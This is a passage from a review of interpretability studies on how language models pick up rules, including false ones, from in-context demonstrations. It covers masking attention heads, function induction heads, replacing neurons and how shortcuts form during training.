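Most are in the early to middle layers. Susceptible heads are mostly in late layers, and their support for the correct operator over the wrong one drops the most when the prompt includes a wrong example.

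The researchers masked five, eight or ten heads of each kind. These were the best results on the operator task:

| Model | Vulnerability heads masked | Susceptible heads masked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +8.5% | +10.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +11.1% | +4.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.9% | +1.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +4.6% | +2.0% |

Masking random heads always lowered accuracy, by 0.4% to 4.9%, so the selection picked out heads that matter. But the paper's headline gain of over 10% applies to only two of the 24 combinations of model, kind of head and number of heads. The gain is also relative, so 10% would raise accuracy from 60% to 66%. Picking the best of three results for each cell also makes the table look slightly too good.

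The gains are small, but unlike in Halawi and colleagues' experiment, prior knowledge can't explain them. Without demonstrations, these models do little better than guess the operator, so the extra correct answers must come from the examples in the prompt. Jiao and colleagues report the gains only for prompts with a wrong example, so we know how far the models moved up on the plot but not whether they also moved left.

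The susceptible heads seem fairly general. In Qwen3-4B, ten of the top 20 susceptible heads were the same for the operators and the invented vocabulary, compared with four of the top 20 vulnerability heads. Masking ten susceptible heads chosen on the vocabulary task improved accuracy on the operators by an average of 3.8% across the models.

### Copying or applying a rule

Removing an attention head that copies labels can correct an answer without showing that the rest of the model has learned a rule. Stronger evidence would be a part of the model that represents the rule and still works when there is nothing to copy.

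In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave Gemma-2 9B sums whose answers were all one too high, such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5". With 16 demonstrations, the model followed this pattern on 86% of new sums. The researchers then replaced the output of six attention heads with their output for ordinary addition, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the output of six random heads had little effect.

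They next added the output of these six heads and three weaker ones to a plain prompt such as "2=2, 3=", where the expected answer is 3. This pushed the model towards 4, and the same shift occurred across the digits. The model can't have copied the 4, because it doesn't appear in the prompt, so the heads evidently carry an instruction to add one, at least for small numbers.

The same heads also help with addition in base 8, but the model has learned only part of that rule. Some sums, such as 60 + 16 = 76, have the same answer in base 8 and base 10, so they are aligned items for a model that adds in base 10. Gemma-2 got 93% of these right. On sums where the two bases give different answers, it got 16% of one kind and 14% of another right, and mostly gave the base-10 answer. Ye and colleagues warn that switching off false induction heads could damage useful abilities, since similar heads contribute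 to tasks like this one.

Literal copying appears to matter less in larger models than Olsson and colleagues suspected. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output represents the task as a whole. They tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. Because many heads do some of both, Yin and Steinhardt switched off induction heads while sparing the strongest function vector heads. In models with more than 1 billion weights, this lowered accuracy about as much as switching off random heads, and much less than switching off function vector heads.

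The two studies disagree partly because they measured different abilities. Olsson and colleagues compared how well a model predicts the 500th and the 50th token of a text, not how well it learns a task from ten demonstrations. Induction heads still matter a great deal for repeated patterns. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing them reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance on artificial sequences, though a model with 3 billion stayed above chance.

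### Replacing neurons

Li and colleagues searched for neurons through which demonstrations of a false rule affect the answer. They used Qwen3-4B Base, which is much smaller than the frontier models on their benchmark. They compared each prompt with a copy without the demonstrations, looking in layers 24 to 35 for neurons that were more active with the demonstrations and directly favoured the false rule's answer. They used 486 false theories for the search and kept 209 for the test.

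In the test, they set the chosen neurons to the values they had without demonstrations. They then measured the change in the margin between the two answers, which is the log-odds of the established rule's answer over the false rule's:

| Neurons replaced | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| 5 | +0.024 |
| 20 | +0.047 |
| 50 | +0.069 |

Replacing random neurons from the same layers had an average effect near zero. The experiment is causal, but the effect is tiny. A change of 0.069 alters the odds by about 7%. If the false answer were twice as likely as the true one, its share of their combined probability would fall from 66.7% to 65.1%. By contrast, deleting the demonstrations from the prompt raised the Reality Rate by about 30 points on average in the Qwen3 base models.

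Most of the demonstrations' influence must therefore pass through other parts of the model. The top-ranked neuron's activity changed in the same direction for only about 60% of the theories. Li and colleagues say the results fit a partly concentrated pathway in the late layers but don't show that these neurons are uniquely responsible.

### When shortcuts and circuits form

An internal test can also give different results at different points in training. Liao and Liang followed their small networks, each with 26 million weights, as they learned to report the current value of an item. At first, many networks simply copied the value at a fixed distance from the end of the document. The best accuracy this shortcut can reach is:

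> highest accuracy = 1 / number of possible distances

With three equally common distances, that is 33.3%, and the networks came within 2% of this ceiling. They then switched abruptly to looking up the item. The switch came earlier when the documents repeated the old value more often:

| Times the old value appeared | Average training step of the switch |
|---|---|
| 3 | 4,220 to 6,100 |
| 5 | 1,740 to 2,660 |
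| 8 | 740 to 1,180 |
| 12 or 16 | about 400 |

The ranges cover the averages from different random seeds. Liao and Liang set the number of repetitions themselves, so their results are causal evidence that the training data affects when the model stops using the shortcut. The data did not reliably determine whether "take the latest value" or "take the rarest value" replaced it.

Testing too early would have given a clear but wrong result. Just before the switch, 32 of the 75 networks responded to the edited documents as if they preferred frequent values, although they had not yet learned to look up the item. Waiting for the switch was not always enough. One network could look up items by step 5,000, but the edit moved it towards the rarest value in only 23% to 36% of documents between steps 6,000 and 10,000. By step 12,000, the figure was 86%. The network's accuracy was 100% at each of these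 steps.
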